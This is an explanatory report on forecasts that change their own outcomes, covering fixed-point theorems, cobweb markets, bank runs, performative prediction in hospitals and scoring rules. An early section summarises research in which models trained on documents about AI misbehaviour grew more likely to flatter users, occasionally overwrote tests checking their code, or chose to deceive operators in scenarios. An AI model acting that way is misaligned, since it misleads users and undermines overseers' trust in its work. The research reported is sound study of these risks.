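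Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that a forecast alone can trigger. The company reaches it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's August report, found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it might imminently meet the threshold for accelerated progress. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met that threshold.

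Publishing the evidence behind a forecast can also affect AI progress. The full evidence would help outsiders judge the forecast, but rivals might also learn from it which methods work. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### Forecasts that become training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes many predictions that AI will deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. These predictions would then be self-fulfilling even if no investor or official read them.

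In early 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Nathan Hu tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The team trained models further on invented documents, with one set describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another claiming that Claude never does it. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users, and they occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Further training of the kind used for commercial assistants removed the most serious behaviour.

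Cameron Tice and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI. They then described situations to each model and measured how often it preferred a misaligned action, such as deceiving its operators:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% |
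| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The differences shrank but did not disappear after the models had further training as assistants.

Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any available evidence on investment or policy. But it does not isolate the effect of forecasts. The text they removed covered AI in general, including fiction and news, and they wrote the added documents for the experiment. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and choosing an action in a short written scenario is different from taking it during a long task.

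The results give little reason to stop publishing warnings. Adding many documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six percentage points, and any single forecast would be a much smaller part of the training text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it by 36 points, so developers can reduce the rate far more by choosing what they train on than forecasters can by withholding warnings.

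## Finding a forecast that stays true once it is published

The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 assume that nobody slows AI development much in response to warnings. Without that assumption, a forecaster needs a fixed point, which is a forecast that still matches the outcome after people have read it and reacted.

Morgenstern thought no forecast could stay true once published, because people would react to every correction the forecaster made. In 1954, two papers gave conditions under which at least one such forecast must exist. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. They assumed that the outcome has upper and lower limits and that it varies continuously with the forecast, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

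### The proof for an election

Voters may move towards a candidate who leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or towards one who trails (the underdog effect). Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote. The actual share cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%.

As the forecast rises gradually from 0 to 100%, the actual share starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Because the actual share never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point.

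Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the shares of five parties, a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer gives the equivalent result.

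The limits matter as well as the continuity. If a price always ended up $1 above the published forecast, however high the forecast was, no forecast would be correct.

Suppose the candidate would get 54% if nobody published a forecast, and the bandwagon effect adds 0.2 points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the published forecast is 54%, the candidate gets 54.8%, so the forecast is too low. A forecast of 55% would come true. If an underdog effect instead subtracted 0.2 points for each point above 50%, the forecast that would come true is about 53.3%.

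The size of the effect depends on why voters react. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) attributes the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. But following a poll can also be rational. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) models an election in which some voters know how able the candidates are, and the rest treat a strong poll as evidence of ability. When public opinion shifts to the right, the less informed voters partly mistake the shift for a sign that the right-wing candidate is more able, so that candidate wins by more than they would have without polls. If voters follow polls for this reason, the response should be weaker when most of them already know the candidates well.

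### Correcting the forecast after each miss

Suppose the queue at a ferry port responds to forecasts just as the delay on the invented road did, but would last 100 minutes if nobody published one:

outcome = 100 − 0.5 × forecast

Publishing 100 brings a queue of 50 minutes. The forecast that holds is 100/1.5, or 66.7.

A forecaster who does not know this rule could publish the previous day's queue each morning. The table also shows a port where drivers respond three times as strongly, so that the outcome is 100 − 1.5 × forecast and the fixed point is 40:

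| Day | Forecast, slope −0.5 | Outcome | Forecast, slope −1.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 32.5 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 | 51.3 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 23.1 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 2.0 |

Each correction multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope. At the first port, the distance halves every day, and the forecasts converge. At the second port, it grows by half every day, even though the first guess was only five minutes off. Since a queue cannot be shorter than zero, the forecasts there end up swinging between 0 and 100.

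The second port still has a correct forecast, 40. A forecaster who knows how the audience will respond can work it out in advance and publish it on the first day. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken the 1954 result to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting for the audience's response can reach a correct forecast if the corrected forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, call this an "admittedly tempting mistake".

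A forecaster who has to learn from errors can still do better than the table shows. If the response is a straight line and nothing else changes, the forecaster can calculate the slope and the fixed point from the first two days. Moving the forecast only part of the way towards each outcome also works. After a forecast of 45 and an outcome of 32.5, going halfway gives a forecast of 38.8. That brings a queue of 41.9, and going halfway again gives 40.3. The same question of convergence arises when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed.

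### Farm prices and rational expectations

Economists had seen this pattern in farming, where growers act on their own forecasts. In the cobweb model, which Nicholas Kaldor described in 1934 and Mordecai Ezekiel developed in 1938, growers expect last year's price to repeat and plant accordingly.

Suppose growers who expect a price of P dollars a bushel grow 10P million bushels, and buyers will take 120 − 20p million at the actual price, p. The price that clears the market is then p = 6 − 0.5P. After a year at $6, growers who expect the same price again produce 60 million bushels, and the price falls to $3. They then produce 30 million, and the price rises to $4.50. The next price is $3.75, and the series approaches $4. On a graph of supply and demand, the path looks like a cobweb. If supply responded more strongly to the price than demand did, the swings would grow, as at the second port.

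In 1961, John Muth objected that growers in this model never notice an obvious pattern. A low price always follows a high one, so a grower could profit by planting more whenever the others plant less. Muth proposed that people have what he called rational expectations, which agree on average with the predictions of the correct economic model. Growers would then expect a price of $4, and the actual price would differ only because of surprises such as the weather.

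This makes the fixed point the normal state of a market rather than a number that a forecaster has to find. Muth concluded that a public forecast of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani described would have little effect unless it contained inside information, since people would already expect what it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that some hoped this line of theory would solve the whole problem of forecasts that change their outcomes.

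It does not explain how growers arrive at $4. Later economists, notably George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, studied whether people who start with wrong expectations can learn the right ones from experience. Averaging past outcomes helps a lot. If the forecaster at the second port published the average of all past queues instead of the latest one, the forecasts after 45 would be 32.5, 41.9 and 40.3. If the response is a straight line that stays the same, averaging converges whenever its slope is below 1, however negative it is.

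In laboratory experiments, people learn some fixed points much more easily than others. In a 2009 study by Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and colleagues, small groups repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their average forecast. When higher forecasts lowered the price, with a slope of about −0.95, groups soon reached the fixed point. When higher forecasts raised the price, with a slope of about 0.95, prices tended to swing slowly around the fixed point or stay away from it. A likely reason is that with a slope of about 0.95, anyone who agrees with the group is nearly right, even if the group is far from the fixed point.

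### When more than one forecast is correct

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. The standard example is Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank run in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1. The bank lends the money, and each dollar returns $1 if the bank calls it in early or $2 if the bank waits. Twenty-five depositors will need cash early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who takes their money out early. If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank pays out $32, the other $68 grows to $136, and the 75 people who waited get $1.81 each.

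But if 79 people withdraw early, the bank owes them $101.12, which is more than it can raise, as CFA Institute's *Bank Runs and Liquidity Crises* (2025) calculates. Anyone who expects this should withdraw too. With these numbers, waiting pays only if fewer than about 56% of depositors withdraw early. If depositors believe a published forecast, the response is therefore:

| Published forecast of early withdrawals | Outcome |
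|---|---|
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

Forecasts of 25% and 100% would each be correct if published. The bank's loans are the same in either case, so a forecaster could not choose between the two by studying its accounts. A forecaster who considers only accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that lets the bank survive.

Changing how depositors respond to a forecast solves this problem better than any forecast could. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes government policies that eliminate self-fulfilling runs, as well as contracts that let a bank suspend withdrawals. Reliable deposit insurance removes the reason to run, so 25% of depositors withdraw whatever the forecast. A bank's promise to stop paying after 25 withdrawals can have the same effect, because the other depositors know that the remaining $68 will be left to grow.

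### When the forecaster does not know the response

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is making a correct private forecast. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) replies that publishing a correct forecast also requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecaster.

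In the grain market, the correct forecast depends on how much growers believe it. If they believe it fully, a forecast of $4 comes true. Suppose instead that last year's price was $6 and growers expect a price halfway between that and the forecast. A forecast of $4 then leads them to expect $5 and grow 50 million bushels, which brings a price of $3.50. The forecast that would come true is $3.60. A forecaster who gets this right may be more widely believed the next year, which would change the correct forecast again.

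It is still worth allowing for the response, even approximately. If the ferry forecaster thinks the slope is −0.5 when it is really −0.7, the published forecast of 66.7 minutes will be off by about 13 minutes. If the forecaster ignored the response and published 100, the forecast would be off by 70.

Palacio-Vera suggests that in some situations the forecaster does not need to know how much people believe the forecast, because people will learn from their own errors. The model has two main types of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing the emptier of two roads, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people correct their expectations by some fraction of the last error.

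Suppose all drivers avoid the road they expect to be crowded, and traffic would balance with 60% of them on road A. If they expect 50% of drivers to take road A, 70% take it. If they then correct their expectation by the full error, they expect 70% the next day and only 50% take it, so the share alternates between 70% and 50% indefinitely. If they correct by only 80% of each error, the share goes from 70% to 54% to 63.6% and gradually settles at 60%. In that case, a public forecast of 60% eventually comes true, even if few drivers believed it at first.

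This is a weaker success than the one in the 1954 papers. The traffic would have settled at 60% without any forecast, and the result doesn't help with a single election, where nobody can correct an error. Palacio-Vera also describes a less encouraging result from 1964, when Kurt Rothschild concluded that the price in the cobweb model never reached equilibrium if the public forecast was wrong.

When everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's credibility matters most. Any forecast that people fully believe comes true, so the forecaster has no outcome to work out privately before publishing. But if people do only half as much as the forecast predicts, publishing 7/8 produces an outcome of 7/16. The forecaster could correctly predict 7/16 in private even though the published forecast of 7/8 turns out wrong.

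A correct public forecast may not exist, even if the forecaster knows exactly how people respond. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. In that model, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

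Publishing a forecast can remove the information it was based on. The economist David Kreps illustrated this in 1977 with an example that can be adapted to a grain market. Suppose a forecaster infers the coming harvest from today's price, which is higher before a bad harvest. Once the forecast is public, traders act on it, and in some markets their trades would bring today's price to the same level before good and bad harvests. The forecaster could then no longer infer the harvest from the price. Without a forecast to act on, the traders would stop reacting, and the price would again be higher before a bad harvest.

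### Jumps and whole numbers

If the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. This happens in the example from Boeken and colleagues, where officials impose distancing only above a threshold. Such thresholds are common. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level. If that level is 70%, and help raises a student's chance of graduating from 65% to 80%, then any forecast below 70% brings help that makes the chance 80%, and any forecast of 70% or more leaves it at 65%, so no forecast is correct.

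With a single variable, only downward jumps can cause this. In the drawing exercise, the line starts on or above the diagonal and can get below it only by crossing it or jumping down over it. The jump in the bank example goes upwards, from 25% to 100%, so it still has fixed points.

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon's proof is invalid for elections because votes are whole numbers, not continuous quantities. Strictly, he is right. Suppose 50 of 100 voters are certain to choose a candidate, 49 are certain not to, and the last voter will choose the candidate only if the forecast is 50 votes or fewer. Any forecast of 50 or fewer then produces 51 votes, and any higher forecast produces 50, so no forecast is exactly right.

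But the best forecast misses by a single vote, which nobody would mind in an electorate of millions. The physicist John Barrow repeated the objection in his book *Impossibility*, and defended it in a letter to Times Higher Education after a review by the economist Steven Durlauf said that it missed the point. Durlauf's argument is the stronger one when the electorate is large and voters do not all react at the same threshold. The objection is serious when a few people decide the outcome, as when a government chooses whether to impose a lockdown.

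Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish a fact about society, and thought the proof redundant because some published election forecasts had already come true. The first point is right, but the theorem only covers what follows if the response is continuous, and someone still has to find out whether it is. The second point is weaker, because a forecast may come true when nobody reacts to it, and such a case is little evidence of what happens when people do.

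### Randomised forecasts

If no single number is correct, a forecaster who makes many forecasts can still aim for calibration, which requires surprisingly little knowledge. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, begin with an event that may or may not happen each day. The forecaster gives it a 0% chance on the first day. After that, the forecast is 100% if the event happened the day before and 0% if it didn't. Over 100 days, the average forecast will be within one percentage point of the event's true frequency, for any sequence of outcomes.

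This is true even if an opponent reads each forecast before choosing the outcome. If half the forecasts were 0% and half were 100%, the opponent could make the event happen after every forecast of 0% and prevent it after every forecast of 100%. The forecasts would average 50% and the event would happen half the time, but every forecast would be as wrong as possible.

More demanding versions of the method make forecasts match outcomes within groups of similar cases and similar forecasts. Perdomo proves that they also work when forecasts change outcomes, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range. This holds for any response function, and the forecaster doesn't need to know it. The forecaster runs the method on a series of cases, keeps every forecasting rule it used, and then picks one at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square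 root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many.

In Perdomo's own example, the chance of an event drops slightly as the forecast passes 50%. The chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50% and one point below it for higher forecasts, so no single forecast is correct. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% of the time after the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. The forecasts are therefore calibrated for anyone who treats 50% and 50.1% as practically the same, although each forecast checked separately is off by about one point.

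These forecasts are always about 50%, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes and are nearly useless for telling which events will happen. Perdomo scores them by squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast near 50% scores about 0.25 every time, the worst possible result in this example. A forecast of 0% makes the event happen only 1% of the time and scores 0.01 on average, as does a forecast of 100%.

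The extreme forecasts do so well because they make the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning about a pattern that already exists. If the event is a student graduating, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, so squared error gives no reason to prefer 100%, even though a forecast of 0% makes the student almost certain to fail.

Randomising also requires many cases that respond in the same way, such as the students in a large school district, so it makes little sense for a single national forecast. With the officials' threshold, the forecaster would choose at random between publishing 50% and slightly more, and that choice would determine whether there was an epidemic.

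### Using a fixed point

A fixed point is most useful to someone whose actions have little effect on the outcome. A café owner at the ferry port can plan for a forecast of 66.7 minutes without guessing how other people will react to it.

If the port's manager opens a second ticket office because of the forecast, the queue will be shorter than 66.7 minutes, unless the forecaster had already allowed for that decision. The manager can't work out how much shorter from the fixed point, and needs a conditional forecast with one number for each staffing plan.

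A fixed point also doesn't necessarily produce the best results. Publishing the false figure of 100 minutes would cut the queue to 50 minutes, at least until drivers stopped believing the port. Whether forecasters gain by reporting a fixed point depends on how they are rewarded.

Nor does a forecast that comes true establish that the forecaster understood the situation. Suppose a town's house prices follow the rule

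outcome = 10 + 0.9 × forecast

with prices in thousands of dollars. The fixed point is 100, but a forecast of 80 brings 82, and a forecast of 90 brings 91. An analyst who published 90 would seem to have an excellent model, and so would a rival who published 80 in an identical town. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare fixed points of this kind to echo chambers, because the data that a forecast produces do not challenge it.

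## Keeping a forecasting model accurate after its forecasts change the data

Forecasters who repeatedly make the same kind of forecast usually retrain their model on new data. If people acted on the earlier forecasts, the new data include the effects of those actions.

Suppose a hospital's model forecasts a 40% risk of a heart attack within a year for each of 100 patients. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients have heart attacks instead of 40. A model retrained on these outcomes, without data on the treatment, forecasts a 20% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose forecast risk is above 30%, they stop treating this group, and 40 of the next 100 patients have heart attacks. The next retraining brings the forecast back to 40%, treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats.

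Training on all past patients instead of the latest 100 does not help. The forecast then settles close to 30%. About half of the groups get treatment, and small movements of the forecast across the threshold decide which ones.

Both figures are correct, because these patients have a 20% risk with treatment and a 40% risk without it. A manager planning beds under the current treatment rule needs the 20% figure, while a doctor deciding whether to treat needs both.

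### Stable models and good models

The original paper on the subject, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), sets out a general theory of this problem. It starts from a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The map extends the idea of the response function from a single published number to a whole model.

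A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use.

The two can differ, as this example adapted from the paper shows. A school has two groups of students of equal size. Before anyone uses a model, 70% of group A and 30% of group B pass an exam. Teachers then put more effort into students with good forecasts. For every percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the student's chance of passing rises or falls by 0.2 percentage points.

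| Model | Forecast for A and B | Pass rate of A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right for both groups. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, but it has the lowest error because it pushes the groups further apart, which makes individual results easier to predict. This lowers Group B's pass rate to 23%, from 30% without a model.

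In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the optimal model has a lower error because it steers the students, not because it learns more about them. If the school replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the new forecasts fit the existing data worse, and this alone would raise the error from 0.188 to 0.194. The change in pass rates then lowers the error by 0.011. A low error after deployment is therefore no evidence that a model has helped anyone, which fits Perdomo's later finding that accurate predictions are always achievable but often undesirable.

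A forecaster can test whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data. Testing whether it is optimal is much harder, because current data do not show what would have happened under other models.

### When repeated retraining settles down

The 1954 theorem established when a correct public forecast exists. Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for models, which also gives a way to reach the stable one. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

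ε < γ/β

The symbols mean:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A high γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β measures how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the parameters during training.

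Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five retrainings remove at least about 97% of the original distance.

For a model that outputs one number and minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Here ε is the absolute value of the response function's slope, which is why daily corrections converged at the ferry port with a slope of −0.5 but not at the port with a slope of −1.5.

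If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but nothing guarantees it. In the hospital, a tiny change in the forecast can switch treatment on or off, so no finite ε describes the response, and the forecast alternates indefinitely. Fybish and Susnjak note that retraining can also end at different stable models depending on where it starts, and that a stable model can have the highest error of all.

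The theorem also requires γ to be above zero, which is not true of most neural networks. Later researchers have proved convergence for some neural networks under other assumptions.

Frequent small updates to the model work well when feedback is weak. When feedback is strong, collecting more data before each release gets closer to the stable model in fewer releases, but it takes more data in total.

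### Prediction models in hospitals

Doctors use predictions to change outcomes, so feedback is normal in medicine. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warned in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They added that refitting the model may not be the best response.

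*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and drugs, the blood pressure does not drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Staff may then lose trust in a model that is saving lives. A record of how often doctors followed the warnings helps to interpret the false alarm rate. If they nearly always did, an apparently high rate may be a sign of success.

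Feedback can also make a harmful model look better. In another of their examples, hospitals offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model forecasts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Hospitals therefore don't offer them ECMO, the patients die, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0%. The model is now stable and very accurate. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of these patients, the data will not show the improvement, because none of them receives the treatment.

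van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. They consider a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and keeps the treatment for patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

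To put invented numbers on this, suppose the two groups are equally large and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow tumours:

| | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Discrimination is a model's ability to tell patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who dies, with ties counting as half. AUC improves here because more patients with fast tumours die.

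The formal result covers a simple setting. Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or nobody. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the share of patients with that feature stays the same. In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, so the change in discrimination reveals whether using the model helped:

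| Treated before | Treated now | If discrimination rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with the best outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Nobody | Patients with the best outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients at highest risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Patients at highest risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy case is in the first row. If the treatment never lowers the chance of survival in either group, discrimination cannot fall in that row, so monitoring discrimination would never reveal the harm. Good discrimination on old data does not protect against the harm either, because the conditions do not depend on it.

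The last row of the table describes the heart-attack case. Discrimination falls because treatment brings the high-risk patients' risk closer to everyone else's, so a hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would end a successful programme. Discrimination can also change because different patients arrive or other treatments improve, so the table is only a guide to interpretation.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can stay calibrated before and after deployment only if using it doesn't change outcomes, either because doctors treat patients as before or because they change treatment only where it has no effect. A hospital that requires calibration in both periods would therefore reject every model that improved outcomes. The stable model in the school example would also fail this test, because it forecasts 75% and 25% where the rates in the old data were 70% and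 30%.

### Forecasting the response over time

In a time series, one action can affect many later values. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, which they presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2025, propose a method for this that forecasts the driver before the outcome:

1. Find the delay at which the driver's past values best match the outcome's. For COVID-19, the driver was people's mobility and the outcome was deaths.
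2. Train a model to predict the driver's next values from its past values.
3. Forecast the outcome from the predicted driver and the outcome's own history.

The researchers added these steps to five existing forecasting models. Average errors fell by 37.1% for weekly COVID-19 deaths up to eight weeks ahead and by 12.8% for traffic up to two hours ahead. In a stricter test, they retrained the COVID-19 models every week from October 2021 to March 2022, and errors fell by 16.3%. The method also predicted the fall in deaths after the Omicron peak sooner.

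Most of the remaining difficulty seems to be predicting the driver. For traffic, supplying the driver's true later values reduced errors by an average of 56.3% in four of the five models.

These results do not establish that the method handles feedback through forecasts. They are better evidence that it can model drivers and their delays. Its inputs do not include published forecasts, so it would give the same answer if nobody had seen one. Mobility may have fallen because people saw deaths rise, and the traffic "driver" was readings from neighbouring sensors, which are related partly because queues spread along roads. The method also assumes that the delay will stay the same as in the training data, and the researchers tested it only on past data.

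### Recording what people did

Without a record of how people responded to a forecast, nobody can tell whether they prevented the predicted event or it was never going to happen. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, describe a shop whose model predicts that a product will run out. The shop orders early, and sales stay steady. A later model trained on sales alone could fit the data as if demand had been steady all along.

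The researchers propose storing each outcome with the data available at the time, the model's version and forecast, the rule for acting on the forecast, the action taken, and the context, including shortages and cases where staff overrode the rule. For one patient in the heart-attack example, the entry might record that version 3 forecast a 40% risk, the rule was to treat above 30%, the doctor followed the rule and treated the patient, and the patient had no heart attack.

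Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a log alone cannot identify the effect of an action. As with measuring a forecast's effect, the action has to vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If every doctor follows the rule, the log contains no untreated patients above 30%. Doctors who override the rule probably do so for patients who differ in ways the log does not capture.

Their paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. It leaves three problems open: agreeing on a minimum standard for logs, estimating effects that carry over into later periods, and designing tests that separate a model's skill from its influence. Solving these problems matters more for AI agents that store the results of their own actions in memory. If an agent's memory includes the steady sales but not the early order, the agent can repeat the shop's mistake without being retrained.

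### What each remedy costs

The most reliable remedy is to keep a randomised comparison group. In the hospital, doctors could leave a random sample of high-risk patients untreated. A sample of 500 would let the hospital estimate the untreated risk to within about four percentage points, but about 100 more people would have heart attacks. Withholding treatment is indefensible when it is already known to work, but easier to justify when its benefit is uncertain or there is not enough for everyone.

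A hospital can instead randomise which units or teams get access to the model. This directly measures whether using the model improves outcomes, and those without it continue to supply data on ordinary care. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed.

A second remedy is to include treatment in the model, so that it predicts a patient's risk both with and without it, for example 20% and 40%. The retrained model can then distinguish patients whose risk is low because they were treated from those whose risk is low without treatment, and the doctor can see how much treatment is expected to help. This requires either trial data or a record of every important reason for treating someone. Suppose half the patients have an untreated risk of 60% and half have 20%, and doctors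 treat only the first half, which lowers their risk to 30%. The record then shows heart attacks in 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, so a model that doesn't account for why patients were treated would wrongly predict that treatment raises risk.

The forecaster can also retrain only on cases where the action is known, for example by leaving out everyone whom doctors treated. This is easy if the hospital keeps good logs, but it discards data and leaves an atypical group of patients. Once doctors follow the 30% rule, every untreated patient is at lower risk, so the model has to extrapolate to high-risk patients, who matter most. Data from before the model's launch can fill this gap for a while, but they go out of date as other care improves.

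Balcarcel and colleagues call ignoring the treatment the least desirable choice. A model that ignores it can still be adequate when nobody uses the model to decide on treatment.

### How much of this comes from deployed systems

The mathematics of retraining is well established, but there is little evidence on how real populations respond to a series of different models. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) knew of no work that had measured a distribution map by deploying models and recording the resulting data. Experiments use either wholly artificial data or, as in the 2020 paper, real data with an invented response.

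This matters most for methods that need many rounds of retraining. Each round takes seconds in a simulation, but a bank that changes its lending model may wait years to see who defaults, and applicants may still be learning how to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this delay when the data have to come from real use. The basic theory also allows people to respond to a model's exact parameters, although they usually see only its predictions or the decisions based on them.

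Medicine has somewhat more direct evidence. In a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak cite research in which self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions affected patients' survival. But the sepsis, ECMO and radiotherapy cases are all hypothetical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues support theirs with simulations, in which harmful models could look better after deployment even when treatment effects were moderate. No one knows how often this happens in hospitals.

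*Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of clinical AI after deployment, reports a clear consensus that models get worse in use, but finds that researchers do not yet understand well which causes matter most in routine care or which signals give early warning. When a hospital's model becomes less accurate, the hospital therefore has little research to help it judge whether the likely cause is successful treatment, a change in its patients or a change in how its staff work.

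## Rewarding and publishing forecasts that influence the outcome

Hospitals compare models by their errors, and forecasting tournaments rank people the same way. When forecasts influence outcomes, scoring by error can reward a forecaster for making the outcome easier to predict instead of forecasting it honestly.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

The Brier score is the usual name for the squared error of a probability forecast, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. The expected score for reporting 70% is

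0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Reporting 60% gives 0.22 and reporting 90% gives 0.25. Whatever the forecaster believes, the honest report has the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

The guarantee that misreporting cannot improve a forecaster's expected score depends on the event having the same probability whatever the forecaster reports. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring, and that most later work also relies on it. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores AI agents on prediction-market questions and states that misreporting cannot improve a Brier score, which is true as long as nobody acts on the agents' forecasts.

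### When a false forecast scores better

Suppose a shop publishes the probability, p, that a new toy will sell out, and shoppers hurry to buy it if that seems likely. The true probability is then 0.2 + 0.6p:

| Published chance | True chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 50% matches the probability that results from publishing it, but it gets the worst expected score of any forecast. A forecaster paid by Brier score would publish 0% or 100%, although either would be off by 20 percentage points.

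If p is the forecast and q is the true chance of the event, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the error in the forecast, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Publishing 100% instead of 50% adds 0.04 to the first term but subtracts 0.09 from the second.

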